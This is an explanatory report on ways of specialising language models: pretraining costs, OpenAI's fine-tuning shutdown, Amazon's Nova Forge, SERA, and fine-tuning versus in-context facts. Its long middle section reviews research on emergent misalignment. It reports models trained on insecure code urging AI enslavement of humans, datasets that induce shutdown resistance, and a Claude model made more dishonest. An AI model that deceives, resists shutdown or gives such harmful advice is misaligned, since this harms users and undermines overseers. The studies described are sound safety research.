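The first two terms describe the loss on the specialist text the model trains on, which keeps falling. The last is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text, which keeps growing with repetition. At first the training loss falls faster than the gap grows, but eventually the gap grows faster and the test loss rises. The constants depend on the specialist share. Using only runs with shares of 5% or less, the researchers correctly predicted that a model with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. An organisation could use a few short runs in the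 same way to choose its share, instead of paying for a full set of long ones.

DatologyAI's headline advice is to add specialist data as early as possible, but waiting worked better in its own experiments with the smaller sets. Few organisations have 300 million tokens of good text on one subject. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells data curation for model training, and its *Insights* page lists Thomson Reuters as both customer and partner. The experiments seem careful, and their main limitation is scale. The largest model had 3 billion weights, and the pretraining was about a thirtieth the length of Olmo 3's. Gains grew with model size within that range. But a company choosing an open model today would start from one already trained on trillions of tokens, probably including a fair amount of chemistry and mathematics, and none of the experiments compares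 specialised pretraining with starting from such a model.

### Paying for the pretraining

The argument that fine-tuning is a false economy rests on the cost of running the model afterwards. If a specialised model with 1 billion weights is as good as a fine-tuned one with 3 billion, its answers cost about a third as much to produce. With enough use, the savings will cover the cost of pretraining.

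A rough version of the calculation needs only two rules of thumb. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so the smaller model costs 6 × 1 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight per token, so the smaller model saves 4 billion operations on every token it serves:

1.2 × 10²¹ / (4 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10¹¹

That is 300 billion tokens. DatologyAI itself estimates a later break-even point, at about 1 trillion. If a typical conversation uses 1,000 tokens, a trillion tokens is a billion conversations. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would take about 270 years to reach that number, while a consumer service with a million a day would take less than three.

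The calculation also assumes that the two models are equally good. That was true for proofs, nearly true for music and plainly false for chemistry, where the 3-billion-weight model kept most of its lead. The calculation also includes only one training run. An organisation has to train again if its documents change or its competitors adopt a better general model, and it may have to do so before it reaches the break-even point.

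### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

For most organisations, the choice depends in practice on what a supplier allows. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Customers uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained and hosted the resulting model. Within about a year, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*.

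OpenAI is now closing the service in stages, on a timetable given on its *Deprecations* page. A later version of the page adds the final shutdown date.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
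| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can't train new models |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their fine-tuned versions |

When OpenAI announced the closure in May, it promised that existing fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. In October it set that retirement for January 14, so a customer who trains a last version of GPT-4.1 on January 6 can expect to use it for eight days. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that Underwood and colleagues made to imitate period prose is also due to stop on January 14. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six, and that customers will have no OpenAI model left on which to retrain. Some may be able to keep an old model running by paying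 for dedicated capacity.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which the company explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. This reverses its position in a 2025 guide for businesses, which compared its standard models to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to having one tailored.

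The explanation is plausible for tone and format. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 good examples and, if they bring no improvement, rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. With a current model, putting 50 short examples in the context can often replace fine-tuning. The explanation is weaker for anything that takes thousands of examples to teach.

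OpenAI may also have contributed to the falling demand by not opening the GPT-5 models to ordinary fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer noted that only versions of GPT-4.1 could be trained on examples, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. By 2026, customers were choosing between a fine-tuned old model and a prompted new one, and many would have preferred the new one whatever the merits of fine-tuning. Another person in the thread suspected that OpenAI wanted the computing capacity for other things, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

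### Nova Forge

Amazon moved in the opposite direction on December 2, 2025, when its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Nova Forge. The service sells access to checkpoints, which are copies of Amazon's Nova models saved partway through training. Customers can continue training from a checkpoint taken after pretraining, midtraining or post-training, and mix their own data with training data that Amazon has selected.

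AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues for this much as DatologyAI does. It says fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come "too late in the development lifecycle", when the model has already settled and is hard to steer towards an unusual subject. Continued pretraining on a company's documents alone causes catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in Amazon's general data is supposed to prevent that, and starting from a checkpoint saves the customer the cost of training from scratch. Customers can also use their own software to score the model's outputs during reinforcement learning. For example, a chemistry program can score the molecules a model designs. The finished model runs on Amazon's cloud.

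AWS gives no measurements in the announcement. DatologyAI's work somewhat supports the idea. In its most similar experiment, it added music only in the last tenth of pretraining, which helped with 30 million tokens but didn't help with 3 million. A customer with a few million tokens of manuals therefore shouldn't expect much from an early checkpoint. DatologyAI also didn't test a model like Nova, which had been through far more training.

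Nova's future is in doubt. In July 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova line, including Premier and Omni, and moving its resources to a single new model. Amazon would continue to support existing customers but would no longer prioritise developing the models. AWS's launch notice for Forge, *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), had advertised early access to Nova 2 Omni. At the end of August, AWS's user guide, also titled *Amazon Nova Forge*, still offered the service to new subscribers, and in more regions than at launch.

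Amazon released Amazon Ergo with open weights on December 1, 2026, so customers can download it, train it on their own data and run it on their own machines (Amazon, 2026, *Introducing Amazon Ergo*). Customers who do this don't depend on Amazon's plans for Nova, but open weights alone don't give them an early checkpoint or Amazon's general data to mix with their own.

### Other ways to fine-tune in late 2026

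OpenAI's decision hasn't ended commercial fine-tuning. According to Sawers, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's in May 2026. Microsoft's *Fine-tuning* guide from the same month describes a service that trains LoRA files. No provider can withdraw fine-tuning from customers who already have a model's weights on disk.

More companies are using that freedom. *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen*, from the analyst firm Forrester, lists several that have trained open-weight models further on proprietary data in the past year. Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey each have such a model for legal work, and the insurer Travelers has one for underwriting. Forrester attributes the trend to better open models and tools. *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow,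 repeats claims that specialised models did 10 to 30 percentage points better on well-defined tasks. Those figures come from practitioners describing their own projects, who rarely report failures.

The opposing view is that most of these projects aren't worth the trouble. Couch (2026), in *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, accepts the usual reasons for fine-tuning, which are high prices, weak privacy guarantees and suppliers withdrawing models, but he expects it to take more engineering than careful prompting and probably to cost more. According to Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, whom Sawers quotes, a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding company Cursor, are training more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Arize sells to the second group, as does Tessl, which published Sawers's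 article.

### A model fine-tuned on one codebase

Private software is a good candidate for training because a company's code may run to millions of lines, use function names that appear nowhere else and follow unwritten conventions. Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI developed SERA, a method for training a small open model on one such codebase.

The difficulty is getting examples. Earlier methods planted a bug in working code, then ran tests to confirm that something had broken and that the repair fixed it, which is slow and needs a lot of computing. SERA skips both steps:

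1. The software picks a function from the codebase, which is in working order, and tells a larger model, the teacher, that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it.
2. The teacher explores the code and changes something. As there was no planted bug, it may handle a missing case, tidy up a clumsy function or correct a comment.
3. A model writes a bug report describing that change.
4. The teacher starts again from the original code with only the report, and produces a second change.
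5. The software compares the two changes line by line. If they overlap enough (half the lines, in an earlier version of the method), the record becomes a training example.

Nobody checks that the changes are correct. This matters less than one might expect, probably because a model mostly learns from a record how to find the relevant files, read them and make a consistent edit. There are 51 types of bug to suggest for each function, so a codebase with 1,000 functions can supply 51,000 starting points.

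Generating 7,000 records took 19 GPU days (one graphics processor running for 19 days), which would cost about $900 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on these records, did as well on the codebase as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, and did better with more records. Dettmers thinks this is because the student had trained on code that the teacher had never seen in training. The teacher read the files as it worked but had to work out the codebase's layout each time, whereas the student could learn it once and keep it in its weights.

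He states the comparison without giving the scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Doing as well as GLM-4.5-Air is also a modest target, since the strongest commercial models were already ahead of it, and he says a model of this size won't match them. The gain is in privacy and running costs, because the company can run the model itself without sending its code to anyone. The model also tends to try to submit its changes after a few rounds of work, because all of its training examples ended that way.

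In an earlier trial by the same team, just 500 examples of searching code made models with 8 billion weights almost as good at it as the leading models of the time. Learning to edit code took many more examples, covering many different bugs, because an edit has to be exactly right. SERA's student needed far fewer records than talkie-1930 because it already knew how to program and had only one codebase to learn.

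### Cost, upkeep and fit

Fine-tuning saves money when it replaces text that the model would otherwise have to read for every answer. If the project costs F, and removes k tokens from each prompt at a price of p per token, it pays for itself after

N = F / (k × p)

answers. Suppose the shop with the 45-day returns policy spends $20,000 on writing examples, testing and training, and can then drop 2,000 tokens of instructions from each prompt. At $1 per million tokens it saves a fifth of a cent per answer, so N is 10 million. At 10,000 answers a day, that takes 1,000 days. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 carries the date April 14, 2025 and is due to shut down 640 days later. The shop would lose its model before it recovered the money, even without counting the discounts that many suppliers give on repeated prompt text. A business with a hundred times the traffic would be ahead in ten days.

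Retiring a base model is expensive for an organisation that has fine-tuned it, because the fine-tuning doesn't transfer to the replacement. A LoRA update BA is trained to adjust one weight matrix W, and it is meaningless when added to a different model's weights. The organisation keeps its examples and tests but has to pay to train and check the new model. A prompt is easier to move, though it may need rewriting too. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's replacement for the models closing in January, reasons before answering by default, which can slow responses and break older software even though each token costs less.

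Open weights remove the deadline, but the organisation then has to run the model itself, and the model falls behind newer ones. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 65.4% on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the previous generation, scored 55.3%, and Anthropic's current Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. A company that fine-tuned an open model this year could therefore be well behind a prompted commercial model on general work, and would need a large gain on its own tasks to compensate.

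| Route | Main cost | When the base model is retired | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Extra tokens for every answer | Test the prompt on the new model and revise it | Style, format, short procedures, a few facts |
| Retrieval | A search system, plus extra tokens | The documents stay as they are | Large or changing collections of facts |
| Fine-tuning a supplier's model | Examples, tests, training | The model stops working; retrain if the supplier offers another | A fixed style or a narrow task at high volume |
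| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | The same, plus running the model | It keeps working; retrain to benefit from a better one | Long procedures, private code |
| Training from an early checkpoint | A large body of text and skilled staff | Depends on the supplier | An unusual kind of text, such as music notation |
| Pretraining from scratch | The whole pretraining run | There is no outside base model; repeat the run to keep up | The same, at enormous volume |

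The computation needed for that last route rises quickly with model size. The 1-billion-weight models in DatologyAI's experiments each needed about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, perhaps 35 days on one Nvidia H100 processor. Pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model took about 2.5 × 10²³, roughly 200 times as much, before any midtraining or post-training.

Results from specialised pretraining and from fine-tuning on code are not good evidence that a model will state an organisation's facts correctly. DatologyAI measured how well models predicted unseen text of the same kind as the specialised training data. A model trained on thousands of contracts could do well on that measure and still give the wrong notice period for a particular client. The organisation can instead put that client's contract in the context, though how accurately models use such documents is a separate matter.

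## Fine-tuning on insecure code and its effect on unrelated answers

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its answers to unrelated questions. A company will usually test the model on the new task but has less reason to test those other answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and then got harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025, and the 2026 paper, in *Nature*, adds further experiments.

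### The experiment and its controls

The training set had 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for programming help without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without pointing it out. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The assistant's function copies the file but also changes its permissions so that anyone on the computer can read, alter or run it.

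After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

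The 20% figure depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered. Training on secure code for the same requests did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

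In the most informative comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for code with security flaws and gave an acceptable reason, such as education. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the difference in behavior came from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intention.

The format of a test question also affects the result, so an ordinary chat test can miss the misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a copy of the model that they had told to be "evil and misaligned". They left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code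 models to answer in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation, based on pretraining, for why fine-tuning on flawed code can affect a model's advice about a marriage. The three work at Anthropic, and they say the idea is older than their paper.

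Pretraining text is full of people and fictional characters. To predict the next line of a novel, or the next post in an online argument, a model needs some representation of what the speaker knows, wants and usually does. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas.

A base model can already work as a simple chatbot if the prompt looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful "Assistant", because the most probable continuation is what such a character would say. Post-training then refines this character by making some replies more probable and others less so.

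On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Given a request x and a reply y, the theory asks what sort of character would reply to x with y, and predicts that training will make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes's rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a probability of 99% on an honest programmer and 1% on a malicious one. The honest programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1% of tasks and the malicious one in 50%. One flawed reply raises the probability of the malicious programmer from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would also give dangerous advice about marriage, so the change affects unrelated answers. But if the user has asked for a flaw, both programmers would supply one, so the example hardly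 changes the probabilities.

If fine-tuning worked by strict Bayesian inference about who wrote the code, 6,000 insecure examples would leave no doubt that the programmer was malicious, yet most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless. One possible reason is that careless programmers also write insecure code, without wanting to harm anyone. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian account is too strong.

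### Old bird names and an assistant that speaks German

The same reasoning applies to a stranger result from 2025, also by a group led by Betley. Training a model on outdated bird names made it answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. People who used those bird names mostly lived in the 19th century, so the names are evidence of when the speaker lived. Talkie-1930 answers like someone from the past because it was pretrained on old text, whereas in this experiment a small amount of fine-tuning brought out a historical character that a modern model had already learned.

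A model can also learn about the Assistant from descriptions. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It could already write German, so the descriptions only had to connect the language with the name.

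In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told that it was being evaluated or could infer this. These results help explain how stories and documents about AI can affect a model's behavior before a developer supplies any example conversations.

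### Changing the prompt to limit what a model learns

If the request changes what an answer implies about the Assistant, a developer can use this by changing the requests in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Researchers rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these answers taught it both habits. When every training example also had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English if that prompt was absent, but often still used capitals. The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, and when they added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the model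 learned to answer in French.

The method also worked on insecure code. When trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model learned to write insecure code but gave almost no harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same prompt worked on a dataset about cheating to get a high score and on one of unpopular tastes in art and music. The last result is odd because unpopular tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos, aren't evil. Training on them nevertheless caused some misalignment, and the prompt reduced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats answers expressing these tastes as signs of bad intent.

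The researchers explain the method using only the training loss. If the added prompt already makes an answer probable, the loss on that answer is small, so training changes the model's general behaviour much less. The prompt's wording has to be relevant. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while one of similar form that didn't mention them failed. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish.

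A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. A developer can therefore compare prompts without running the training each time. But a well-aligned model may not follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many prompts failed to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because the model rejected them. After trying ten rewordings of one prompt, the researchers chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

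The unwanted trait remains fairly easy to bring back. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including one that only described the assistant as writing code, made their treated models misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies used in commercial training made misaligned behaviour less frequent, but certain prompts, some of them harmless, could still trigger it. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve emergent misalignment, the method also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to.

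### Evidence from inside the models, and rival explanations

If fine-tuning selects a character the model learned in pretraining, the internal features it strengthens should also be active when that kind of character appears in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features in 2025 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features, few of which are active at once. In misaligned versions of GPT-4o, they found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active than before fine-tuning. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less harmful.

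In another 2025 study that Marks and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and flattery. The same directions were involved whether the trait came from a system prompt, from examples in the context or from training. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make them overrepresented in what researchers find.

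Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general evil persona. They think the harm spreads from the training examples to similar questions. For each test question, they compared the original model's internal state with its average state on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(state on the question, average state on the training prompts)

Here cos is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In 12 combinations of model and harmful training set, questions farther from the training data got less harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the pattern held without exception. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

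Presenting the same content as code instead of as a request for advice lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that different harmful datasets all change a model along the same internal direction. Medical and financial advice gave roughly the same direction, but insecure code gave quite a different one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

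These findings make a single "evil" switch unlikely. Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil, and found no relation between distance and harm in the latter on average. That average is less convincing because it combines a correlation of −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another. A persona account could also allow the context to influence which character the model adopts. But a developer can't use that account to predict how far from the training examples the bad character will appear, while distance gives at least a rough prediction.

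Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning damages the model's safety training, as Jeremiah Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this view, since models that were better aligned at the start lost more of their alignment. However, Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. That model answered every question with code, so they had to put their questions inside a small web application, and it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code.

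Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters, and any goals belong to the Assistant character. At the other, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. In an intermediate case, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no character has that aim.

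One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against pure simulation. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one, and had the model complete the user's sentence. It completed the sentence with the side of the coin that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. In wider tests of this kind, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability, so post-training had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues also expect that much longer post-training could teach goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona.

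They explain some other awkward cases, such as a model contradicting itself about 3 + 5, as failed attempts to simulate a character. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any mistake a person wouldn't make could count as a failed simulation.

### Harmless-looking training data

Few customers train on deliberately insecure code. A more common problem is that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can happen even when the customer doesn't intend it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that small datasets can be enough and that LoRA doesn't prevent the weakening. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for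 every token.

One likely cause of weakened refusals is that a typical customer's examples all show the assistant doing what the user asked, so every training step favours compliance. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests, though, so a test of refusals won't detect emergent misalignment, and a customer needs a separate test for it.

Ordinary-looking data can have other side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 training sets that looked fairly ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it resist shutdown or answer as if in the 19th century. Most had about 150 questions with answers. One had questions about everyday matters, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

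The researchers then asked 21 machine-learning specialists to read some of the sets and predict the effect. The specialists were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best AI system tested was right 86% of the time. Reading the data and asking what sort of character would write it does not seem to be a reliable check. However, the test was hard, because the search had favoured sets with unexpected effects.

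For the same reason, the collection doesn't show how often a customer's data will cause side effects. The researchers searched for side effects using a model with only 1.7 billion weights, many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. Still, 72% of the datasets also affected all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion weights.

Developers also run into this problem. Ye and colleagues report that training data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

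### How common the effect is in recent models

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs for each. To rule out any effects of fine-tuning on code in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, including harmful advice as well as insecure code. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they measured

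shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The tests excluded questions on the same subject as the training data.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
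| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little only because three-quarters of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention, and the researchers' LoRA files didn't modify that mechanism. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

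Fine-tuning on insecure code made these models more discriminatory, but their average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was zero. The dramatic original result therefore seems to depend on large models, or on a few particular ones. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiment on them.

### Preventing and reversing it

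Stopping fine-tuning early may help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the model at some point had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet measurably worse on unrelated questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point after 8 of 40 steps in one run. Betley and colleagues, who tracked a different model, doubted that stopping early would work. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, stopping early only hid the problem, because hostile prompts still brought out the misalignment. Better pretraining is not a reliable defence either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that all four of Tice and colleagues' main models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved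 AIs.

A few bad examples in a large set are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, which mixed good and bad examples and found that at least 75% of the code had to be insecure for emergent misalignment to appear. In the trading-ship experiment, by contrast, 2% of the examples were enough to change a model's choices. Those examples settled a question that the other 98% had left open, whereas secure code is evidence that whoever wrote it is not a bad programmer.

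It is less clear how much good data is needed to reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues found that a fairly small number of harmless examples helped a lot, even when they came from a different subject. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again.

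No study has established how many corrective examples a customer needs to repair the model reliably. Customers who used LoRA and kept the update as a separate file can undo the damage completely by removing that file. They can then change the data or the training prompts and retrain the original model.

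## Invented facts: learned by fine-tuning or read in the prompt

Customers also fine-tune models to teach them facts, such as the shop's 45-day returns policy. A model that has learned a fact should be able to use it in ways the training examples don't spell out. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They fine-tuned the model on made-up facts or put the same facts in its context, then asked questions that required a little reasoning.

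### Why the facts were nonsense

Pretraining data may include any real fact, so a right answer about Paris or Aristotle wouldn't show where the model learned it. The researchers therefore wrote most of their facts in invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". Without the training text, the model scored about as well as guessing, so neither pretraining nor the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

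Tests that use nonsense words probably understate how well a model uses a document about real products and people, because nonsense is hard to read. One of the datasets described fictional celebrities with ordinary names, and when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words, the model did much worse with the facts in its context.

### The four tests

The reversal test had 100 comparisons like the one about femp, each in ten training examples with different opening words. The researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" or "glon are more dangerous than femp". They ran the same kind of test on Berglund and colleagues' dataset of fictional celebrities. For example, after training on text that described Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", the model had to pick her name from four options, given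 only the description.

In the syllogism test, the model learned pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to conclude that all troff are yomp.

The third test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers copied its structure from the real world but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopaedia-style articles. Some questions only rephrased a fact, while others required a reversal or a syllogism. Each wrong option was true of something else in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't find the answer by noticing which words usually went together.

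For the last test, the articles gave only one fact about certain categories, which was the larger category each belonged to. The model had to work out the rest from that.

### One sentence by both routes

When the training sentence is "femp are more dangerous than glon", the last term of the fine-tuning loss is

−log p("glon" | "femp are more dangerous than")

so a gradient step makes "glon" more probable after that phrase. The reversed question needs a different probability:

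p("less dangerous than femp" | "glon are")

The loss does not include it. Training may even make the wrong answer more likely, because it has made the phrase "more dangerous than" more probable in general.

When the sentence is in the context, attention can combine information from "femp", "more dangerous" and "glon" as the model processes "glon are". The model has already learned from many ordinary comparisons in pretraining that if one thing is taller than another, the second is shorter, so it only has to apply this pattern to new words.

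Berglund and colleagues coined the term "reversal curse" for the failure after fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it is misleading to summarise this, as people often do, as a model learning "A is B" and being unable to say "B is A", since swapping two names doesn't always give a valid statement. If training presents A, a relation R and then B, the proper test gives the model B and the inverse relation and asks for A. For femp and glon, the test has to replace "more dangerous than" with "less dangerous than".

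The reversal curse is consistent with the experiment in which a model learned from descriptions that the assistant Pangolin responds in German. In that experiment, the prompt contained the name and the model had to produce the language, so the name came before the language, as it did in the training sentence.

### Near zero and near ceiling

The result was clearest for the celebrities. With the whole dataset in its context, the model chose the right name almost every time. After plain fine-tuning, it was almost never right, while guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuning set also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred those names, whatever the question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that learning new facts makes the answer words more probable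 even in irrelevant contexts.

The gaps were smaller on the other tests. Context still worked better than fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons. On syllogisms, fine-tuning did somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because a few forms of syllogism can be answered by association. A model that has often seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" without using any logic.

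Fine-tuned models could also make some reversals within the hierarchy. If the articles include the fact that eagles have wings, and birds generally have wings, the model can also connect eagles with birds through that shared trait. Facts about a real company are usually connected in this way too, so the celebrity result is close to the worst case.

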